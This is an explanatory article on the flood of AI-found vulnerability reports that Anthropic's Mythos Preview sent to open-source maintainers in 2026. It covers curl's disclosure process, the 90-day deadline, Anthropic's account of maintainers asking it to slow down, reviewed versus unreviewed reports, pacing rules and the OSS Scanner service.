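# Open-source maintainers' requests that Anthropic slow its Mythos Preview vulnerability reports in 2026

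## What a vulnerability report asks of an open-source maintainer

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, change and reuse, and much of the internet runs on it. Each project's maintainers review changes, fix bugs and make releases, often unpaid and in their spare time. Some bugs are vulnerabilities, which an attacker could use to do harm. By custom, whoever finds one tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to write a patch, the code change that fixes it, before telling anyone else. In 2026 AI models began finding vulnerabilities faster than many projects could patch them, and on 22 May the AI company Anthropic said some maintainers had asked it to slow its reports.

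Those reports came from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and withheld from general release. The company judged that the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people, and Anthropic had not yet built safeguards to block misuse. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, describes two early finds. One was a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. The other was a 16-year-old bug in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had hit five million times.

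Anthropic gave the model to defenders through Project Glasswing, which began with eleven partners, including Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its *Project Glasswing* update (2026) of 22 May reports that this scan had produced 23,019 candidates, which are suspected vulnerabilities, and that no person had yet checked most of them. Bugs from the scan go to maintainers outside Anthropic, usually volunteers, who have to do the remaining work, whereas a company that finds a bug in its own product can give it to its own engineers.

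### One report at curl, from receipt to installation

curl is a program and code library for transferring data over networks, and it sits inside phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. Daniel Stenberg, who founded it almost thirty years ago and is still a lead developer, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, described how the project handles a report. Seven experienced maintainers made up the security team, and three or four reports a week were reaching them. The project has since changed part of this: as Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments*, a late-2026 post on his blog daniel.haxx.se, curl now handles its less serious reports in public. The 2025 version shows the older, private route.

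A report arrives through HackerOne, a website for handling such reports, where only the reporter and the security team can see it. The team answers within an hour on average. Several members then check whether the claim is true, which takes from hours to several days. They run any code the reporter sent to trigger the bug and ask the reporter questions. The team also needs this code, called a reproducer, because it later becomes a test for the fix. Stenberg points out in *Do excellent vulnerability reports* that a reporter who leaves it out only shifts the work of writing it to the team. In 2025 most reports went no further than this stage because the team found no security problem in them.

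After reproducing a bug, a maintainer still has to decide whether it is a vulnerability. That depends on the project's threat model, meaning what the software is meant to protect and against whom. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) gives the example of a program that already requires root access, or full administrative control of the machine. If such a program can take privileged actions, nobody has gained any access they lacked. The curl team's long list of exclusions includes small memory leaks, most crashes that a malicious server can provoke, and faults that appear only when a programmer uses the library in an undocumented way. A report can therefore describe a bug accurately but be wrong about its danger, and a maintainer has to understand the bug fairly well to tell.

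If the bug counts, the team and the reporter agree on a severity. curl's four levels are Low, Medium, High and Critical. Low means the problem is very hard to exploit or unlikely to be exploited. Critical means a remote attacker without a login could easily take over a system in a common configuration. Many organisations instead use a numerical score called CVSS, which the curl team rejects as a broken system that often fails to reflect all the factors involved.

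The team and the reporter next draft a first version of the patch together, partly to check that they have understood the problem. Google Project Zero (2019), Google's vulnerability research team, recalls several occasions on which an initial patch was incomplete or introduced another vulnerability, and any change to old code risks a regression, the breaking of something that used to work. Patches therefore need time for testing, but testing a curl patch can expose the vulnerability, because the project's whole test system works on public source code. The 2025 process handled this according to severity. A Low or Medium fix went into the public code at once, with no mention of security, and was tested for weeks before the next release. A High or Critical fix was kept private until about 48 hours before release. Some researchers would object to this compromise. Project Zero regards a public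 source-code patch as usually equivalent to publishing the vulnerability, since attackers read patches too.

Before the release, somebody also writes an advisory telling users what the bug is, what harm it can do and which versions have it. To identify those versions, the team has to find the exact change that introduced the bug, possibly decades ago. About a week before the release, curl warns the makers of open-source operating systems through a closed mailing list so that they can prepare their own updates. Releases come every eight weeks, and the team publishes the advisory on the same day as the new version.

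The advisory carries an identifier, normally a CVE number from an international catalogue that gives each vulnerability a common name. GitHub, which hosts much open-source code, issues its own identifiers, called GHSAs after GitHub Security Advisories. A vulnerability may have both, or neither if the maintainers ship a fix without an advisory. Deciding whether a bug deserves a CVE can take longer than fixing it. In December 2025 curl fixed a flaw in how it checked certificates for hostnames that begin with a dot, which the internet's naming system does not allow. The team thought the conditions too far-fetched for a CVE. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which adjudicates such disputes, and MITRE asked for curl's reasoning in February, May and June. Stenberg sent much the same answer each time. MITRE ruled in curl's favour on 24 June 2026, more than six months after the fix.

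None of this protects users until they install the new version. Each curl CVE also means that security teams around the world must find and update their copies of the software. Stenberg considers this work a drawback of publishing any CVE, and a reason to refuse one for a purely theoretical problem.

On 15 September 2026, an Anthropic employee reported one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time, a memory error that could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on the victim's machine. The curl team confirmed it within hours and decided to bring the next release forward. It shortened the release cycle only from eight weeks to six because it still wanted to follow its procedures and avoid introducing new mistakes in haste. The fix shipped about a month after the report.

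### Why finding outpaces fixing

In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg gave figures for the time the curl team spent reading reports. Each report occupied three or four people for between 30 minutes and three hours, which adds up to between one and a half and twelve hours of work. At three or four reports a week, the team would spend roughly 5 to 48 hours on them. Some members had perhaps three hours a week for all their work on curl.

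He was complaining about worthless reports, many of them written by AI, but accurate ones usually take more work because the maintainer can't just dismiss them and has to produce a patch, an advisory and a release. In *The pressure* (2026), published four days after Anthropic's May statement, Stenberg described days spent verifying claims, assessing their importance, writing patches, tracing when bugs first appeared, drafting advisories and corresponding with everyone involved. By then the reports were much better than before, and more than one was arriving each day.

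Finding vulnerabilities, by contrast, has become easy to repeat. CNCF recommends that maintainers who want to scan their own code ask a model to list the source files most likely to contain vulnerabilities, then give it each file in turn with a one-sentence instruction to find one. A company can do this with thousands of files at once. If somebody catches a wrong answer before it reaches a maintainer, the company loses only some computing time.

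AI has made some of the later work easier. Writing a good reproducer used to take real skill and now takes "a prompt or two", in Stenberg's words. *curl on OSS-Scanner*, his account of a batch of AI findings that Anthropic sent in November 2026, reports that some of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but that more often a person had to analyse the report and write the fix. The models also remained bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability, which depends on what the project has promised and how people use the software, and much of that is hard to learn from the code. CNCF encourages maintainers to draft fixes with AI, but warns that the developer who submits the code is accountable for it. AI also doesn't speed up installation at hospitals and banks that test every update first.

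CNCF divides the process into scanning, triage (checking which reports are real and which matter most), fixing and releasing, and installation by users. Many projects were already stuck at triage. Kubernetes, a large and well-organised project for running software across many machines, had a heavy triage load and was starting to get stuck at fixing too. On its public dashboard (2026), Anthropic says that independent human triage and review limits its own rate as well. Once a project reaches its limit at any of these stages, further scanning lengthens the backlog without increasing the number of fixes per month.

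### Coordinated disclosure and the 90-day deadline

Coordinated disclosure is the practice of reporting a vulnerability privately and publishing it only after a fix or an agreed deadline. Privacy keeps the details from attackers while users have no patch to install. The deadline is there because software makers were often slow to fix bugs reported privately. Google's researchers let makers choose the disclosure date for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months, while some never came. Meanwhile, Google's Project Zero had growing evidence that attackers were finding or buying many of the same bugs, so keeping a report private did not necessarily protect users.

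The 90-day disclosure deadline is a custom, and other organisations have used different ones. When Google (2015) extended Project Zero's deadline to the rest of the company, it cited a 45-day policy at CERT, an incident-response centre, and a 120-day policy at ZDI, a programme that buys vulnerabilities from researchers. Google called its own choice middle-of-the-road and added a 14-day grace period for software makers with a patch about to ship. Under a later version of the rule, which Willis (2025) kept, Project Zero waits a further 30 days before publishing the details if the maker fixes the bug within 90, so that users have time to update. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps the 90-day deadline for reports made before 1 January 2027 and sets shorter ones after that.

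The deadline has worked, by Project Zero's own figures. Of 2,131 vulnerabilities up to July 2025, software makers fixed 95.5 per cent in time, and Project Zero published 95 without a patch. It argues that publishing so few helps attackers little, since turning one of its reports into a working attack takes substantial further effort. But many of those makers were large companies with paid security staff, and the argument assumes that few bugs go unfixed and that attacks take a lot of work to build. Models like Mythos Preview make both assumptions less safe.

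Between November 2020 and March 2021, GitHub interviewed nine maintainers for *An analysis on developer-security researcher interactions in the vulnerability disclosure process*. Most found a 90-day disclosure deadline reasonable, though they wanted some flexibility and a say in the date. The sample was small, and the interviews took place before the surge in reports. A surge makes the deadline harder to meet because the 90 days for each report start when it arrives. Suppose a project can release a fix for one report a week, or about twelve in 90 days. If thirty reports arrive on the same morning, about eighteen will miss the deadline, even if each one alone would have been easy to fix in time. If the same thirty arrived one a week, the project could meet every deadline.

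Anthropic's dashboard for 2 November 2026 lists 5,087 vulnerabilities as "disclosed", meaning that Anthropic has reported them to maintainers, not that the details are public. Anthropic explains in *About this dashboard* (2026) that the public learns the project's name and the type of bug only when the disclosure window closes. When Anthropic wrote in May that maintainers had asked it to slow its "disclosures", it was referring to the private reports. Below, "reported" means sent privately to maintainers and "published" means made public with details.

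## What Anthropic said about the requests in May 2026

The public evidence for the requests is one sentence in the update that Anthropic posted on 22 May. Anthropic wrote that maintainers already faced a deluge of low-quality, AI-written bug reports. Several had told the company that they were severely short of capacity, and "some have even asked us to slow down our rate of our disclosures". Anthropic said they asked because they needed more time to design patches. It added that a high- or critical-severity bug found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average.

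### What the sentence leaves out

Anthropic said that "several" maintainers had complained of overload and that "some" had asked for a slower rate. The second group appears to be part of the first, and it could be as small as two people. Anthropic had by then sent reports to 281 projects, but it did not indicate what share of them the second group represented.

The maintainers' stated reason was about designing patches, which comes after triage, so they had apparently accepted at least some of the reports as real and were held up by the repairs. This is a different complaint from the one about worthless AI reports, although Anthropic did not separate the two. Having someone check reports first helps a maintainer who receives many false ones, but not one who lacks the time to fix real bugs.

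Anthropic did not name the maintainers or projects, date the requests, or give the rate anyone had asked for. A maintainer might have wanted one report a week or a complete pause until the next release. Anthropic also did not specify which reports they wanted slowed. An outside security firm or Anthropic's staff had reviewed some of the reports, but Anthropic sent another 1,129 directly, without that review. It said it sometimes does this because maintainers ask for it, so at least a few maintainers wanted the unreviewed findings, presumably to get them sooner, while others wanted reports to arrive more slowly.

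Most importantly, Anthropic did not say whether it agreed to the requests. It described its pace as "relatively slow", which might mean that it had already held back for maintainers' sake. But it also wrote that it was aiming to report hundreds more confirmed vulnerabilities "as quickly as possible". The slow pace may simply reflect Anthropic's own limits. In November, Anthropic still said on its dashboard that many confirmed bugs had not gone to maintainers "due to capacity limitations", and it did not mention any requests.

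In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), posted on 2 June, Anthropic promised to work on making reports easier to triage and act on, but did not mention the requests again. Anthropic had not changed the May passage by July. Its closest statement to a policy on pace is in the dashboard's glossary, where it explains that its teams contact maintainers according to the severity of the findings and "existing maintainer volume". This suggests that Anthropic considers a project's load, though it gives no rate or example. As of early December 2026, no maintainer appears to have said publicly that they made one of the requests.

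### 530 reported, 75 patched

By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity bugs to open-source maintainers. The maintainers had patched 75, or 14 per cent, and 65 of those had public advisories. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed vulnerabilities of similar severity. If it had reported them all that day, the number of reported but unpatched serious bugs would have risen from 455 to 1,282.

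The figure of 530 is uncertain because Anthropic used Claude's own severity ratings for the direct reports. Mythos Preview rated 175 of those reports high or critical, and it tends to rate bugs too high. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) describes how Echo, a software supply chain company, compared ratings for 27 published vulnerabilities. The model had rated eight of them Critical, but only one was still Critical after independent scoring and review by the affected maintainers. Another of the eight was in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates long-running jobs. Its maintainers scored the bug 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential.

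Most of the corrections were milder than that. The model put 23 of the 27 in the top two levels, and the later assessments put 17 there. In Anthropic's own larger sample of 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed 62.4 per cent as real and that severe. If the 175 direct reports were confirmed at the same rate, the 530 would fall to about 464, and patched bugs would still be a small minority.

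Anthropic offered three reasons for the low number of patches. One was that it was still early in the 90-day window, and Anthropic expected many more patches soon. That's plausible, but Anthropic did not say when it had sent the 530 reports, so nobody outside the company can work out how many patches to expect by 22 May. Another was that Anthropic thought it was undercounting. When maintainers fix a bug without an advisory, Anthropic has to use Claude to search for the patch. The ten patched bugs with no advisory show that such fixes exist, but not how many others Anthropic missed.

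Anthropic called the low volume of patches a "genuine problem" and conceded that even at its "relatively slow pace", Mythos Preview was adding to an overloaded system. It seems to have meant slow compared with how fast the model finds bugs, and that pace could still be too fast for two volunteers. The concession makes the maintainers' requests easier to believe, because Anthropic accepted that its own reports were part of the load, along with the junk reports other people send.

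### The two-week average

The two-week average is hard to reconcile with the 14 per cent patched. If serious bugs typically took two weeks to patch, most of those reported before early May should have had a patch by the 22nd. Either Anthropic had reported most of the 530 bugs within the previous couple of weeks, or the average understates how long patching took. It almost certainly understates it somewhat, because it could include only bugs that had already been patched, at most 75 of the 530, and so left out the slow ones.

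An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A project receives 20 reports on the same day. Forty-five days later, its maintainers have patched three of the bugs, after 7, 14 and 21 days. The average time to patch those three is 14 days, which anyone could truthfully report as two weeks, but the other 17 bugs are still open after 45 days. If the maintainers patched all 17 the next day, the average for the whole batch would be about 41 days. If those 17 took the full 90 days, it would be about 79.

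A better measure would track every report from the day Anthropic sent it and give the share patched after, for example, 14, 30 and 60 days, including unpatched bugs in the total. Anthropic did not publish such a measure with the May update. It also didn't define when it starts or stops counting the time to a patch, and a fix can be ready well before it is released to users.

Even a sound average would explain little about the requests, because two weeks could involve one hour of work or fifty. An average over many projects also doesn't show how many bugs each maintainer had open at once, which is probably why some of them asked for more time.

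### How the press retold the requests

Much of the coverage left out the maintainers' requests. The Hacker News (2026), Paganini (2026) in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, and The Next Web in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* all wrote about the difficulty of patching without mentioning that maintainers had asked for a slower rate. The Next Web's opening summary also mixes up the numbers. It compares 97 patches with more than 10,000 critical flaws in 1,000 open-source projects, as if maintainers had fixed under 1 per cent. But the 10,000 mainly counts flaws that Anthropic's partners found in their own software, and the 97 covers open-source patches of every severity. The comparable figures are 75 patches and 530 flaws.

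CSO Online's *Project Glasswing has uncovered 10,000 vulnerabilities* (2026) quoted the sentence accurately and asked analyst Mark Tauschek of Info-Tech Research Group about it. He attributed the requests to a capacity problem, not resistance to better security. The problem, in his view, had been building for years in projects run by small teams or volunteers, often people with day jobs. The article was less careful with Anthropic's admission. It reported that the security ecosystem is already overloaded but left out that Mythos Preview is making it worse.

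Other retellings changed the meaning in small but important ways. In *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, Ticong (2026) writes that maintainers needed more time "to respond". Responding could mean just reading and answering a report, and better-written reports would help with that much more than with designing a patch. Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* (2026) does not mention the requests but reports that Anthropic called maintainers a major bottleneck. Anthropic had blamed limited human capacity at every step, including triage and reporting, which are largely the job of Anthropic and the security firms it hires.

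The security newsletter Resilient Cyber went furthest, calling the requests the most telling detail in the update and concluding that maintainers wanted fewer reports rather than better ones. Anthropic's sentence does not support this conclusion. Maintainers had asked for a slower rate, which is compatible with receiving every report eventually, and Anthropic did not mention whether they had also asked for better reports. The newsletter also described the pace as "throttled", which implies a deliberate limit, and reported the two-week average as a median. A two-week median for all the reported bugs would mean that half had a patch within two weeks, which would make the 14 per cent even harder to explain.

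Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* described project maintainers as "getting flooded and getting angry", but did not cite the requests. Its author mostly blamed people who send unchecked AI reports in the hope of a reward, and thought the organisations with access to Mythos Preview were mature enough to validate their findings before reporting them. If that is right, Anthropic may have been the only sender likely to listen to some of the maintainers who asked it to slow down.

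### How far to trust Anthropic's account

Anthropic took part in these conversations, so it knows whether they happened. Inventing them would have been risky, since any of the maintainers it writes to could have contradicted it, and admitting that volunteers want its help to arrive more slowly is a little embarrassing for a company. Anthropic's statement is therefore decent evidence that more than one maintainer made such a request. It is hard to tell from the statement how common the wish was, because maintainers who were coping had no reason to raise the matter, and some who were not may never have replied.

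Outsiders also can't check how faithful the summary is. Anthropic condensed an unknown number of messages into one clause with one reason. If a maintainer had also complained about inflated severity ratings, as the Temporal team might have, readers of the update would not know. On 8 June, the security writer Bruce Schneier objected to this kind of reporting in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026). He found it weird that so few of the bugs had patches, suspected something fishy in the data, and complained that Anthropic withheld the details and "just says 'trust us'". Anthropic's reasons partly explain the patch count, but his complaint about missing detail is harder to answer for the requests. Anthropic publishes cryptographic fingerprints of its findings so that others can check the details once they become public, but it has published nothing comparable for what maintainers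 told it.

Anthropic's interests could have biased its account in either direction. Saying that its model finds real bugs faster than people can fix them advertises the model, and in the same update Anthropic promoted Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes. Blaming the low patch count on maintainers' lack of time also draws attention away from any faults in the reports. But Anthropic was urging developers to patch faster, because it expected other companies to have similar models soon. That gave it a reason to play down how many maintainers wanted it to slow its reports, and by how much.

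Ottenheimer, who writes the security blog flyingpenguin, is much more hostile to the update. Anthropic had announced that the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 had helped Claude Security customers patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. He argues that if Anthropic's models could write fixes for paying customers, sending open-source projects reports without fixes would produce "a predictable request to slow down", and that it looks like "pressure to pay for protection".

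Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, which probably explains much of it. Ottenheimer doesn't have the evidence about motive that the charge of extortion needs, but he has a point about the remedy. Maintainers who lacked time to design patches might have gained more from a sound draft patch than from a delay, so the contents of Anthropic's reports matter a good deal.

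## How Anthropic delivered its reports and limited their pace

Anthropic sent maintainers reviewed reports, on bugs that someone had already confirmed, and direct reports, which maintainers had to check themselves. By 22 May, it had sent 467 reviewed reports and 1,129 direct ones. About 71 per cent were direct, although Anthropic's descriptions of its process mostly concern the reviewed kind.

### Reviewed reports

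A reviewed report starts as a candidate vulnerability. Anthropic passes each candidate to one of six outside security firms, giving priority to those that look most serious. The firm reproduces the bug, decides whether it is real and reassesses its severity. The firm or Anthropic then checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report for the maintainers. In a few cases, Anthropic's own staff do all of this.

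Under its policy, Anthropic labels these reports as AI-discovered. If its tools have produced a possible patch, it includes the patch and offers to work with the maintainer on a production-quality fix. Anthropic did not say in May how many reports came with a patch.

By 22 May reviewers had examined 1,900 candidates and rejected 174, about one in eleven. Most of the candidates were real bugs, so the review spared maintainers relatively few false alarms. It probably helped more by correcting severity, since reviewers upheld fewer than two-thirds of Mythos Preview's high and critical ratings.

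A maintainer could still reject a reviewed report. Anthropic counts a bug as confirmed even if somebody has already reported it, or if it falls outside the project's threat model and the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. The check for existing fixes was also imperfect. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, written in June for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity found several bugs whose patches seemed to predate Anthropic's report, and suggested that the maintainers may have fixed them independently. He also mentioned a bug in the encryption software OpenSSL that another company, AISLE, had found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic reported it.

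Anthropic had reported only 467 of the 1,726 bugs that reviewers had confirmed, leaving 1,259 unreported. It did not need to report some of these because the maintainers already knew about them. Anthropic attributed the delay in reporting the others to "capacity limitations", which most naturally refers to its own capacity and its contractors'. If the phrase also covers maintainers' capacity, Anthropic may have been holding back some of these reports for the maintainers' sake.

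### Direct reports

The earliest known case came in February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, when it was testing an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, on the Firefox web browser. According to Anthropic, three of its researchers checked the first bug before filing it with Mozilla, which makes Firefox. By the time they submitted it, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. A Mozilla researcher contacted Anthropic, discussed how each side worked, and encouraged it to send everything in bulk without checking it, including crashes that might be unrelated to security. Anthropic eventually filed 112 reports. Mozilla issued 22 CVEs and rated 14 of those vulnerabilities high severity.

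Mozilla could cope with the reports because it had the staff. In Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Mozilla's Grinstead calls them "a large influx" and compares the effort of handling them to a security incident response. Mozilla pulled in several engineering teams to check the findings and write patches. It also told Anthropic which kinds of crash it cared about, and Anthropic changed what it sent. A project with two volunteers could invite reports in the same way but would struggle to check and patch them.

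As of May, nobody outside the receiving projects had checked the 1,129 direct reports. If they were wrong as often as the reviewed candidates, about 100 were false. This estimate is rough because reviewers concentrated on candidates with serious ratings, while Mythos Preview had rated only 175 of the direct reports high or critical. Maintainers had to investigate all the reports to find the false ones.

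It is unclear whether maintainers asked for all of these reports. On its May dashboard, Anthropic labelled them as sent to maintainers "at their request" and explained that it reported directly when maintainers specifically wanted untriaged findings. By 2 November, Anthropic had dropped those words from the label and wrote that some vulnerabilities go to maintainers without the independent check, and that this "also happens" when maintainers ask for it. The word "also" suggests that Anthropic sends some unreviewed reports that nobody requested, but Anthropic does not explain when or why.

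The new wording may be a careless edit, or it may mean that Anthropic began sending unrequested direct reports after May or noticed that the May description was wrong. Anthropic was still giving the older account in early October, when, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026), it announced that it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for them. It later lowered its count of direct reports after finding that many of them duplicated its other findings, which review might have caught earlier.

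If maintainers had invited every direct report, those who asked Anthropic to slow down were either receiving reviewed reports or had invited more than they could handle. If some direct reports were uninvited, Anthropic may have been sending unchecked findings to people who hadn't asked for them and didn't have time to sort them.

The direct reports fit badly with Anthropic's policy that every report it sends "generally reflects a finding that a human security researcher has reviewed". The word "generally" allows for exceptions, but in May the exceptions outnumbered the reviewed reports by more than two to one. Anthropic's Cheng had made a stronger claim in April, in a VentureBeat interview quoted in the blog post *Anthropic: A PR Buzz Champion*. He told the technology site that the company's contractors were "manually validating every bug report before we send it out". Mozilla had already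 received its batch of unchecked reports by then. Cheng may have meant only the reports that went through contractors, but a maintainer would not have understood that from what he said.

In May, Anthropic seems to have treated direct reports as covered by its disclosure policy. It counted the 175 serious ones among the 530 bugs that it described as still early in the 90-day window. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that the version announced in November excludes AI findings that no person has reviewed. Treating unreviewed reports as outside the policy is one way to defend it, but the promise to pace reports is in the same policy. On that reading, Anthropic has made no such promise about direct reports, which it can produce fastest.

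### The pacing rules

In the policy, Anthropic says it aims to "pace our submissions to what maintainers can actually absorb". It also commits to contacting a project's maintainers before sending them large volumes of findings, to try to agree on a pace they can sustain. These limits do not apply to bugs that attackers are already exploiting.

Anthropic published its policy, which included a pacing rule, on 6 March, eleven weeks before its May statement. SC Media's *Mozilla fixes 22 Firefox vulnerabilities discovered by Anthropic’s Claude AI* described the rule about large volumes at the time. In April, Cheng recited the rule to VentureBeat in the same words the policy now uses. Neither SC Media's summary nor Cheng's quoted remarks mention the exception for exploited bugs, so Anthropic may have added it later.

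Anthropic had undertaken to contact a project before sending it a large batch of reports. Some maintainers may have asked for a slower rate in reply, which would mean the rule was working. But "slow down" suggests that reports were already arriving too fast. Maintainers may have agreed to a pace that proved too much once the patches began to pile up, or Anthropic may not have thought the numbers large enough to ask about. By 22 May it had sent an average of fewer than six reports to each of the 281 projects. Anthropic might reasonably not call six a large volume, but six real vulnerabilities could take up a volunteer's free time for months.

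The rule commits Anthropic only to "reaching out in an effort to agree" with the maintainer, although SC Media's summary describes the company as "first reaching an agreement". Anthropic does not define a large volume or say what it will do if maintainers never answer or if they name a pace that it considers dangerously slow. It also makes no commitment about a maintainer who accepts one pace and later wants a slower one, which may well be the situation behind some of the requests.

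Pacing the reports gives maintainers time that they can't easily get later, because once a report arrives, a maintainer who needs more time has to ask for an extension.

### The deadlines for reports made in 2026

Reports made in 2026 fall under the spring version of the policy, which sets a 90-day deadline. According to Garrity, that version gives a 14-day extension to maintainers who are making progress as the deadline approaches, and lets Anthropic adjust deadlines in extenuating circumstances. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic aims to take a bug to an outside vulnerability coordinator if the maintainer does not respond within 30 days, and that bugs under active attack have a seven-day deadline.

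Garrity found the policy contradictory about when Anthropic would disclose details after a patch. In one passage, Anthropic said it aimed to share details after 90 days or once a patch was out, whichever came first. In another, it said it would generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The two passages probably describe separate stages, a basic notice and then the full account. In its May update, Anthropic described the timeline more simply as 90 days, or around 45 days after the patch if one arrives sooner.

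Suppose Anthropic reported a bug on 1 March. If the maintainers didn't release a patch, Anthropic could publish on 30 May. If they released one on 20 March, Anthropic would publish the full details around 4 May. If they released it on 20 May, Anthropic would wait until about 4 July, past the original deadline. The deadline therefore applies to releasing the patch, and users still have time to install one released shortly before it.

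These terms are workable for a project with one or two open reports, but an extra two weeks doesn't help much with twenty. The 30-day rule could be worse for an overloaded project, because a maintainer who stops replying under too many reports will next hear from an outside coordinator while the deadline keeps running. The policy doesn't treat that silence as a sign that Anthropic should send fewer reports.

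Anthropic was more lenient in practice, though perhaps not always on purpose. In June, Garrity counted ten bugs on Anthropic's public list that had passed 90 days without publication. Anthropic had barely updated the list in the three weeks since its launch, so he wondered whether it would follow through on its deadlines at all. By November the leniency was deliberate. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic was giving maintainers another 30 days on high- and critical-severity bugs that had already passed the 90-day mark.

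### OSS Scanner

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that looks for vulnerabilities in open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. Direct reporting, previously occasional, became a standing arrangement. Anthropic says the reports are "fully model-generated, without human review or triage" and that some may be wrong, according to Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*.

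Anthropic's reason was the backlog. It had collected more than 29,000 candidates in six months, and people had reviewed only about 6,000. In June, Garrity had calculated that clearing the backlog at the existing rate would take about 2.4 years, even counting the direct reports. He expected other researchers to find many of the same bugs in the meantime, and worried that attackers would too.

OSS Scanner is modelled on OSS-Fuzz, which Google has run since 2016 and which feeds programs random data until something breaks, a technique called fuzzing. According to Infobae, a project applies through OSS Scanner's public GitHub repository by proposing a configuration file that describes the project and supplying a test environment cut off from the internet. Anthropic decides case by case and favours projects that matter to infrastructure and users' security. Infobae, citing The Hacker News, reports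 that the repository had received 116 proposed changes by the time of the announcement, but it is unclear how many were applications.

An accepted project gets a first scan and a bundle of reports by email. Later scans look for new vulnerabilities and for ones that earlier scans missed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* explains that maintainers can tell Anthropic what to test, which inputs an attacker might control, how to rate severity and what kind of patches they want. Supplying their threat model before the scan starts could prevent much wasted work.

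The reports are also meant to cover some of the slower work that follows the discovery of a bug. *Anthropic lancia OSS Scanner, scansioni di sicurezza gratuite con l’IA* (2026), from the Italian site TuttoTech, lists their contents as a self-contained way to reproduce the bug, an explanation, information to help trace when it entered the code and, where available, a proposed patch. At curl, people had been doing most of this work by hand.

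Anthropic does not impose a 90-day deadline on these reports because it has not confirmed them. If it later validates one through its ordinary process, a 90-day period may begin when it tells the maintainers it has done so. A project that enrols therefore learns of some bugs earlier and has time to work on them before any deadline begins.

Maintainers can pause the reports, or leave the service and go back to receiving only reports under Anthropic's standard process. This gives them firmer control than the pacing rule does, because they can stop the reports without reaching an agreement with Anthropic. The control is still rather crude, because Anthropic sets the frequency of scans according to demand and how widely people use the software. The first bundle may also be the largest, and it arrives before maintainers know how much work it will involve.

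#### Anthropic's test of the scanner

Anthropic asked experienced penetration testers to assess 97 findings, from 48 projects, that an early version of the scanner had rated high or critical. Anthropic reported that 85 met its criteria for coordinated disclosure. Another 11 were genuine but duplicated known problems or other findings from the scan, and one was invalid.

One of the 97 findings was invalid, which is a very good result and much better than the one in eleven that reviewers had rejected by May. With a sample this small, the true rate of invalid findings could still be around 5 per cent. Duplicates were a bigger problem, at 11 per cent, and somebody at the project has to recognise each one. Maintainers can learn little from the test about the less serious findings, which may be less reliable. Nor can they learn what receiving a large batch at once is like, because the test averaged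 two findings per project.

The testers judged the findings by Anthropic's criteria, not by whether the maintainers would want to fix them. Anthropic acknowledges that the scanner can overstate severity or get a project's security assumptions wrong. A penetration tester from outside the project could easily miss the second kind of error.

Anthropic advises teams to enrol only if they already keep up with verified high- and critical-severity reports and have time to investigate more. Some large projects will meet these conditions. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, quoted in Anthropic's launch coverage, said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better, even when they were raw model output. He particularly valued working exploits because engineers can use them to verify bugs immediately.

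The same advice implies that the maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down should not join OSS Scanner. They will still get reviewed reports, which Anthropic says it will keep sending, especially to projects that can't check reports themselves. Unlike OSS Scanner, the reviewed route has no pause option, so the projects with the most time to spare have the clearest way to stop Anthropic's reports. OSS Scanner might indirectly help projects on the reviewed route if it gives the security firms more time to review their bugs, but faster review would also mean more confirmed bugs to report to those projects.

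### Reports outside Anthropic's control

These rules cover only the bugs that Anthropic finds itself. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, confidentiality terms kept partners' findings largely inside the programme. Anthropic loosened the terms on 18 May, four days before it mentioned the maintainers' requests. Partners could then share findings with other companies, regulators, the press and the public. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* also lists open-source maintainers. An Anthropic spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal, as Tech Brew reported, that partners had initially wanted confidentiality and that Anthropic changed the terms so that important information could spread more widely.

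The change was sensible, since a bank that finds a vulnerability in an open-source library should be able to tell the people who can fix it. But Anthropic doesn't control the pace of partners' reports, so several partners could write to the same maintainer in the same week. Partners still have to follow the norms of responsible disclosure by allowing reasonable time for a patch and withholding details that attackers could use (Quartz, 2026), but those norms don't limit how many reports a maintainer receives at once.

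Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, while Anthropic's own open-source scanning found 5,500 between April and October. The partners' bugs were in their own systems, and many were presumably in private code that volunteers won't have to fix. But large companies also build on open-source software, so even a small share of the 129,000 would add noticeably to maintainers' work. In October Anthropic also opened its less restricted tools to more defenders, including individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities.

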